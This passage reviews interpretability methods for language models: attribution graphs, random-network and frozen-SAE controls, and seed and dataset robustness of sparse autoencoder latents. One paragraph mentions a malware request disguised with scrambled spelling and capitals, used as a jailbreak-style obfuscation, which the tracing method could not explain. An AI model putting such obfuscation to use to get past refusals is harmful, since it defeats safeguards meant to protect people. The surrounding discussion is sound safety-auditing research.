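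Another approach avoids transcoders by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and report that the neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Because the graph uses the model's own neurons, it has no reconstruction error, but it still needs pruning and labels.

### What pruning and grouping remove

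The scores so far describe graphs before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues also score pruned graphs, counting everything removed as error. For one prompt whose answer is an acronym, completeness was 0.87 after light pruning (236 nodes left), 0.70 at the default setting (55 nodes), and 0.58 after heavier pruning (27 nodes).

They chose the default by hand, as a compromise between preserving important paths and keeping the graph readable. Other researchers use different limits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) first keeps the 4,096 most influential latents, then prunes to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* starts from 7,500 latents. Any such rule favours a few strong causes over many weak ones. If 100 latents each carry 0.2% of the influence, the rule may remove all of them, even though together they carry 20%.

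Grouping latents into supernodes removes more detail. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG)", Ameisen and colleagues found three latents that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They grouped all three because only the initial D matters here. That seems reasonable, but it depends on what the researcher thinks the mechanism is. In another example, a group for Michael Jordan includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

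Labels can also be wrong. When the researchers studied addition, they could test each latent on every pair of two-digit numbers, a complete check that few subjects allow. They found that they had misread several latents by relying on text examples alone. One latent that they thought represented any sum ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams, which often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that mark the prompt as a maths problem. A completeness score for the underlying graph therefore does not apply to the diagram in the paper.

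Some researchers have automated the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt, using different names, and then groups latents by how they respond to the variants. A summary of the work, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two prompts about capital cities. *ADAG* (2026) clusters latents by their connections and has a language model describe each cluster. Automation makes the grouping repeatable, but the groups can still be wrong.

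### Why the model attended to a token

A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains little. The model probably attended to that token because it followed "Aunt", but the graph leaves out this step.

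The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model used attention to select the option. No error node marks this kind of gap, so a graph could have perfect scores and still omit the decisive step.

Researchers can trace the structure of attention scores. An attention score determines how much one token draws from another, and the model computes it by multiplying a vector from the first token with a vector from the second. If each vector is a sum of contributions from latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents. In the "Aunt Sally" case, an important pair might be a latent for "Aunt" at the current token and a latent for "follows Aunt" at "Sally". With 100 active latents at each token, there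 are 10,000 pairs for a single attention head, one of several units in a layer that move information in parallel.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns by interactions between latents and add this information to the attribution graph. Not every later graph includes this extension. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (May 2026) still freezes attention, so a reader should check which version of the method produced the graph.

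### Latents that matter because they are off

An inactive latent has a strength of zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero and the graph leaves it out, even though the model's answer may depend on that latent being inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case of this in Haiku. Some latents represent being unable to answer a question and are active by default. When a question mentions a well-known person, other latents suppress them, and the model answers. Suppose a "can't answer" latent receives +5 from the default route and −8 from a latent for the person's name. Its total input is −3, so it stays off. The graph omits both the latent and the −8 input, even though this suppression is why the model answered.

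A CLT has tens of millions of inactive latents on any prompt, too many to include in a readable graph. To find the ones that matter, the researchers compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on latents that were active on at least one of the two. This requires a good guess about which prompts to compare.

### Behaviour on other prompts

The errors and the attention patterns both come from a single run of the model, so an attribution graph describes one prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image generator and notes that its graphs are also specific to a prompt, because it freezes attention for each one.

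Attribution graphs can also represent the same mechanism with different latents on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The CLT may have split one concept into many latents, so comparing the twelve graphs latent by latent could make one mechanism for saying "during" look like many.

The weights between a CLT's latents along the residual stream stay the same across prompts. But many of the largest connect latents that never activate on the same text, so they have no effect in practice. The researchers obtained a readable general diagram for two-digit addition by keeping only latents that were active on such problems, but for most subjects they found the general connections hard to understand.

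### How often the method works

The local replacement model always agrees with the original on the prompt it was built for because it includes error nodes. Without error nodes and with attention running normally, the best replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, the CLT on its own often fails to reproduce the behaviour that the graph is meant to explain.

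The success rate for the graphs is lower still. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, informally estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call them a biased sample. Even in those examples, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found latents for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme or the CLT had missed the plan.

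Ameisen and colleagues could not trace Haiku's refusal of one malware request back to its source. The request was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The CLT was probably trained on little text of this kind. A safety auditor would particularly want an explanation of how a model handles disguised requests. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing suspicious with their method should reduce concern about a model only slightly.

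### Testing a graph by changing the model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing latents in that model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" latents became weaker, while the latents for saying a capital barely changed. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the latents before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

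Not every successful prediction is evidence, however. Suppose a graph shows that latent A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. The researchers suppress A by computing the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. They freeze attention here too. B's activation will almost certainly fall, because the experiment applies the same weights that produced the edge from A to B. The informative results are the effects on C and the word. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

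The researchers also chose how strongly to change each latent and at which layer. Setting a latent to zero often had little effect on the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" latent had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times its normal strength had a clear one. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Results obtained this way show that the latents can influence the answer, but they give little information about how much the latents normally do.

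Some predictions were wrong in their details. For 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91.

In broader tests on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each latent in the graph and compared its predicted influence on later latents with the measured effect. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same rank order, was 0.72. This is a good result for such a complicated system, although some of the agreement may come from effects that the experiment guarantees.

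A harder test compared how the same changes spread through the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger cross-layer transcoders matched the direction of the changes slightly worse and their size much worse, even though they reconstructed activations better. The evidence for a path therefore weakens as the path gets longer, and the most interesting explanations rely on long paths.

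Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood. They can therefore check the graph for missing steps by comparing it with an independent account, which they can't do for Haiku.

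## Running the tool on random networks and random features

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a very large number of points without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 points are unrelated to the photographs, about 500 will still pass a test at the 5% level.

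In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, an early transformer language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Like the salmon result, the correlations come from running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers tested many directions in many layers, left out the correction on purpose, and don't expect the correlations to survive one. The probe, by contrast, succeeded because the words in the input already differ and random weights don't erase the difference, as with the French latent in a random network.

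One control for any interpretability tool is to run it where there is nothing learned to find. If the tool still gives the same result, that result isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

### A significance test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this control into a significance test:

1. Run the tool on the trained network and record a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
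2. Make *B* copies of the network with fresh random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, including the training of a new probe, and record the scores *T*₁ to *T*_B.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe is 84% accurate on the trained network and between 71% and 80% accurate on 19 random ones. No random network reaches 84%, so *p* = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 1/20, or 0.05. The added 1 counts the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of 20 similar networks and would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. If one random network had reached 85%, *p* would be 2/20, or 0.10.

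With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. A researcher who tests every layer needs more networks, because running many tests makes false positives more likely, as in the salmon study. For a model with 12 layers, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, and reaching that lower threshold takes at least 239 random networks. A test at the 5% level still passes up to one in 20 results that don't depend on training, so Méloux and colleagues go too far when they write that no dead salmon artifacts can remain after a test against fully random networks.

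The test covered three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences from the activations of the trained BERT. Every layer did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The later layers came closer to doing so. In the second task, probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only the middle layers beat the random networks.

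The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the model's token embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers do add something, but researchers should subtract what the embeddings already contain before crediting the layers with building a map of the world.

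BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The words of a review already reveal a good deal about its sentiment, so the trained layers have little room to improve on random ones. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech and suggest testing a property that a linear probe can't read from the tokens.

### Earlier controls for saliency maps and probes

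Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. When Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps in 2018 by randomising the classifier's weights, some still looked plausible. Edges in a photograph stand out whether or not the classifier has learned anything, so a map that outlines a bird may reflect the photograph more than the classifier.

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a control that randomises the labels rather than the network. Their control tasks give each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising each word's label. If a powerful probe is 95% accurate on parts of speech and 90% accurate on arbitrary labels, its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that the activations reflect them, because the probe can learn almost any labelling. A simpler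 probe with scores of 94% and 60% gives much better evidence. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which is 5 points for the powerful probe and 34 for the simpler one.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared five versions of each of five Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights.

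| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | The model's own embeddings before training |
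| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

In the noise control, the same word has a different vector each time it appears, so no latent should have a consistent meaning. The control therefore shows how low the scores are when there is no consistent meaning to find.

The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at various layers, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each latent. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

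In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. On reconstruction measures, including the fraction of variance explained, the trained and random versions were also broadly closer to each other than to the noise control. Results were similar when the researchers trained the SAEs on ten times as much text for two models, and when they changed the dictionary size for a third.

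The random versions of the smallest model had relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. A check that works on a tiny model may therefore stop working on the larger models that people most want to explain. However, Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and none is close to the size of a current commercial model.

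The interpretability score also did not distinguish poor SAEs from better ones. On the model with a billion weights, the researchers trained SAEs with far fewer latents and only four active at a time. These explained clearly less of the variance than the larger SAEs, but their interpretability scores were similar.

Loss recovered could not be used for comparison. A random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE inserted, so there is no performance for the SAE to preserve.

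### How many tokens activate a latent

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which it was most active and calculated the share *p*ₜ of its total activation that fell on each token *t*. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active only on the word "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.4. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

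A latent from the step 0 version of the largest model shows why such latents score well. It was labeled "The token 'old' indicating age" and had an entropy of 0 and an interpretability score of 0.971. But the passages that activated it most included ones containing "Bartholdy" and "Euromold", where "old" has nothing to do with age. The label gives the wrong meaning but still predicts almost perfectly where the latent is active, because the latent responds to the letters "old".

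Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because latents from the noise control also had high entropy, responding to many tokens in no consistent way. In the largest trained model, some latents with high entropy also had high interpretability scores, so their labels predicted which tokens they responded to even though those tokens varied widely. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse labels. Heap and colleagues describe entropy as only an indirect measure of how abstract a latent is. Trained models also have useful latents for single words, which have low entropy.

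In chess experiments, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a rare concept often has its own rare word, so a latent for the word looks like a latent for the concept. In a list of chess moves, there is no single token for a knight attacking two pieces at once.

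### How a random network passes on structure

Suppose an activation *x* is a sum of feature directions, with a strength for each feature. In symbols, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* lists the strengths, most of which are zero. A layer that multiplies the activation by a matrix *W* produces

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The strengths in *z* have not changed. If the direction for French text was (1, 0) and the direction for program code was (0, 1), a random matrix might turn them into (2, −1) and (1, 1). An SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones, and its latent for French will be active on the same passages.

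Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, for which this argument is only approximate. Heap and colleagues tested it by passing artificial data with sparse features through a small random network with a nonlinear step. SAEs could rebuild the output from few latents, but they did nearly as well when the input was random noise, which suggests that random networks can also create sparse-looking structure. The researchers leave open whether the structure in transformers comes more from the text or from the random weights. The SAE would give a fair description of the text in the first case and describe the weights in the second, but in neither case would it describe something the network learned.

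### A synthetic test with 3,200 known features

Running a tool on a random network shows what it reports when the model has learned nothing, but not whether it finds the right features when they exist. To test that, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, though a researcher studying a real model would not know either number.

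In the simpler version of the test, all the features were equally common. Three of the SAE types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each activation, which leaves less room for other solutions.

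In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The feature frequencies help explain how an SAE can recover so few features yet explain so much of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^(−5.5) and 10^(−1.2). With this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE that learns only those features already gets most of its explained-variance score.

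The simpler version needs a different explanation, because the SAEs scored well there with almost no correct features. A large dictionary offers many ways to approximate the same activation. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% (0.34²) of the vector's squared length. After 20 such steps, only about 8% (0.88²⁰) remains. This rough calculation assumes a slower, more careful search than an SAE performs, but it shows that a good reconstruction doesn't require the right dictionary.

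The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on a published test with correlated features. TopK again recovered the features best, and the other three matched the features poorly despite high explained variance.

### SAEs with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines whose training was restricted. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In the first baseline, the decoder's directions are fixed at random. In the second, the encoder's weights are fixed at random, so what each latent responds to is random apart from a learned threshold. In the third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can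 change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, using a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each SAE had 73,728 latents. The results below are for the BatchTopK type with about 160 latents active at a time.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
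| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the single latent that best detects a concept, such as a news topic or a programming language, and measures how accurately it does so. The editing test changes one fact and checks whether others stay the same. For example, the researchers transfer some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini label 200 latents from each SAE and predict from the labels which passages would activate them. The predictions were about 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 87 to 88% for the soft-frozen one.

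Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither baseline does well on both tasks.

Some of the gaps between the frozen and fully trained SAEs are also larger than they look, because guessing already gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. Probing measures what the encoder detects, so the SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer comparison. It achieves 62% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing, while the SAE with a frozen decoder, whose encoder was free to learn, achieves 87%. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. These results are still surprisingly good for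 random detectors. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because its latents can move a long way towards a feature. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, the minimum allowed, can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of being able to reach a given feature exactly. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to such a feature, the probing accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the good scores don't depend entirely on the looser limit.

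The researchers repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3 8B. Across all three sites, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so a non-significant difference may be too small for three runs to detect.

The editing test could hardly have distinguished a good SAE from a useless one at the two additional sites. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 there, and most baselines scored nearly as well. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing.

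### What a failed control implies for a single latent

Both groups of researchers draw conclusions only about the scores. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't imply that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are critiquing evaluation methods, not judging SAEs. Even when the average scores are equal, some of the trained model's latents may represent things that no random network does.

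A researcher studying a single latent needs to test that latent directly. For example, a "French text" latent might only recognise French words. "Pain" is a word in both French and English, so a latent that responds to individual tokens will respond to it equally in "du pain frais" and "pain in the knee", while one that represents the language of the passage should respond only in the French phrase. The researcher can then check whether the best matching latent in each of several random networks makes the same distinction. Random attention layers also mix in some context, so she should measure this rather than assume that the random networks will fail.

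*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem how to tell whether structure that a tool finds in a model's activations comes from the input data, the model's processing or the researchers' expectations. Comparing the model with a random network helps most with separating the effects of the data from those of the processing. It does little about expectations, since the same people, or the same labelling model, interpret both sets of results.

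### Choosing a control that fits the claim

Controls differ in what they remove, so researchers should test a claim against a control that removes what the claim is about and preserves as much else as possible. Most of the controls below appear in Méloux and colleagues' list.

| Claim | Control | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the network this property | Randomise all the weights | The text and the architecture |
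| The layers add to what the embeddings contain | Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | Everything the embeddings learned |
| One layer is responsible | Randomise that layer only | Everything the other layers learned |
| The property appeared late in training | Use an earlier version of the model | Everything learned by that point |
| Individual neurons represent the property | Rotate the activations at random | All distances and angles between activations |
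| The probe reads the property and doesn't memorise it | Use arbitrary labels | The activations |
| Training the SAE found the latents | Freeze parts of the SAE at random values | The trained model's activations |

A poorly chosen control can make the result meaningless. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because fitting the probe to the rotated activations can find a direction rotated to match. The probe will therefore always fail this control, even if training the network produced everything the probe detects.

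A control can also be too easy to pass. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights matched the trained weights in mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than untrained (step 0) networks did. If a tool's results for the trained model differ only from its results for the step 0 networks, the difference may come from the size of the weights rather than anything they represent.

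For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data as the SAE under study. They also recommend repeating the runs where possible and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure instead of a single pass or fail. Each SAE in their experiments took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Many of Méloux and colleagues' controls take less compute, since rotating activations or randomising one layer doesn't require retraining the model.

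### What remains unproved after a tool passes

If a result beats those from random networks, training made a difference to the score. The label could still be wrong, the model might not use the property, and another SAE trained on the same activations might not find it again.

Biderman and colleagues describe a pattern in image classifiers that training had produced but that turned out to be unhelpful. Some neurons respond to only one class of object, so they seemed a natural place to start explaining a classifier. Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that these neurons damage the model's performance, and Ranadive and colleagues explained them in 2023 as remnants of early training. A comparison with random networks could have shown that training produced the neurons, but not that the finished classifier would perform better without them.

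Beating random networks also doesn't rule out rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues call the requirement to rule them out identifiability. Méloux and colleagues consider a lack of identifiability a deeper problem than false positives, because testing more random networks can't solve it. They recommend intervening on the model's parts in more targeted ways, and reporting all the explanations that remain instead of picking one.

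Attribution graphs are harder to check this way. A random network doesn't answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of Texas, so there is no answer for a graph to explain. Researchers could instead freeze parts of a transcoder at random values and see whether its graphs for the trained model score as well and look as convincing as those from a fully trained transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues say their method would apply to transcoders, but they have not tried it.

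## Repeating the analysis with other data, seeds and settings

A result that no random network reproduces may still depend on the researcher's choice of text, random seed, dictionary size and method of scoring labels. If her explanation describes the model, it should still hold when she chooses differently. She can check this by repeating the analysis with one choice changed at a time and seeing which parts of the explanation change.

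A changed explanation is stronger evidence of an artifact when the researcher changed only the seed than when she changed the text. The seed only sets the random numbers from which the tool's training starts, so nothing about the model can depend on it. Different text can change an explanation for good reasons. For example, a latent for program code will look different on novels, which contain no code.

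### Other collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT's final layer. In a collection of questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on which collection they used.

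To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences without telling them how the groups were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups of sentences that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the groups of random sentences, but also in 82% of the groups that came from random directions in activation space. Across four collections, a neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns.

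Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. Sentences with similar content have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. Sorting a collection along any direction therefore tends to put sentences from one part of its region at the top, and these resemble one another whether or not the direction means anything. Similarly, the ten most north-easterly restaurants in a city may all serve noodles because they are in one neighbourhood. This wouldn't show a general link between north-east and noodles, since the ten in another city would serve something else.

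Some patterns did appear in both the novels and Wikipedia. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 27% of the neuron-word pairs tested in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. For 5.9% of pairs, the frequency rose steadily in both collections or fell steadily in both, compared with about 3% expected by chance if the collections were unrelated.

The paper recommends testing every label on several collections. Comparing the activation values also helps. When the researchers compared the ten most active sentences from two collections, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases, so a sentence near the top of one collection might be unremarkable in another. The experiment used neurons, not SAE latents, but labels for latents are usually based on the same kind of evidence.

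### Another random seed

Training adjusts an SAE's random starting weights step by step, and two runs with different seeds can end with different weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160m. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the seed.

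The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the latents' encoder weights and once on their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

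Training more SAEs with different seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents that had no match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight, and the curve fitted to this share levelled off above zero.

Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One was labeled "abbreviated country name" in Supreme Court citations, and this label predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865). Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. On average, latents that appeared with more seeds had better labels. A latent that recurs is therefore a better candidate for a feature of the model, but one that doesn't recur may still describe a real pattern in the activations.

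This problem affects explanations made of several latents more. If each of five latents has a 42% chance of recurring, independently of the others, all five will recur in 1.3% of new runs (0.42⁵). The real figure is probably higher, since researchers tend to build explanations from latents with clear labels.

The matching rule is also strict, so the 42% figure doesn't mean that the other 58% of latents are wrong. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for a concept, and the other splits the concept equally among three latents at right angles to each other. The single latent has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the three, so it counts as unmatched even though the other SAE contains the same information.

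The overlap between two SAEs fell as their dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at a time, and it rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, but those SAEs were smaller and trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that this older type was more stable than the newer TopK type.

According to researchers at Google DeepMind, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Comparing two of these SAEs therefore can't show whether results depend on the seed, and some of the agreement between them may come from sharing it.

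### A larger or smaller dictionary

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one latent often splits into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Gemma Scope SAE that has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm as long as researchers find all the resulting latents.

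Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE from the collection, one latent was active on most tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81. On the token "short", this latent was inactive and a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The model can spell "short", and a linear probe on the same activations detected the S.

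The training objective produces this gap even when the model represents everything cleanly. Suppose the model has a direction *s* for "starts with S" and a direction *t* for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "sun" is *s*, and the activation for "short" is *s* + *t*. An SAE with two latents can rebuild both activations perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
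|---|---|---|
| The S latent responds to | *s* | *s* but not *t* |
| The S latent adds | *s* | *s* |
| The "short" latent adds | *t* | *s* + *t* |
| Strengths on "sun" (S, "short") | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "short" (S, "short") | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total strength on "short" | 2 | 1 |

In the absorption column, the "short" latent supplies both directions, so the S latent isn't needed on "short". The encoder can turn the S latent off there by taking the dot product of the activation with *s* − *t*, which gives 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

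The sparsity penalty is proportional to total strength. Let *p* be the share of tokens that are "short" and *q* the share that are other words starting with S. The average strength of the two latents is then

$$\text{separate: } 2p + q \qquad\qquad \text{absorption: } p + q$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, the penalized quantity is 0.07 without absorption and 0.06 with it. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so any positive penalty favors absorption. Training can also reach absorption in small steps, because if the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the *s* direction, the penalized quantity is *p*(2 − δ) + *q*, which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1.

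Many SAEs require each decoder direction to have length 1. The merged direction *s* + *t* has length √2, so the "short" latent needs a strength of about 1.41, and the penalty is 0.064. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents has no such penalty, but merging two latents allows a third to be active.

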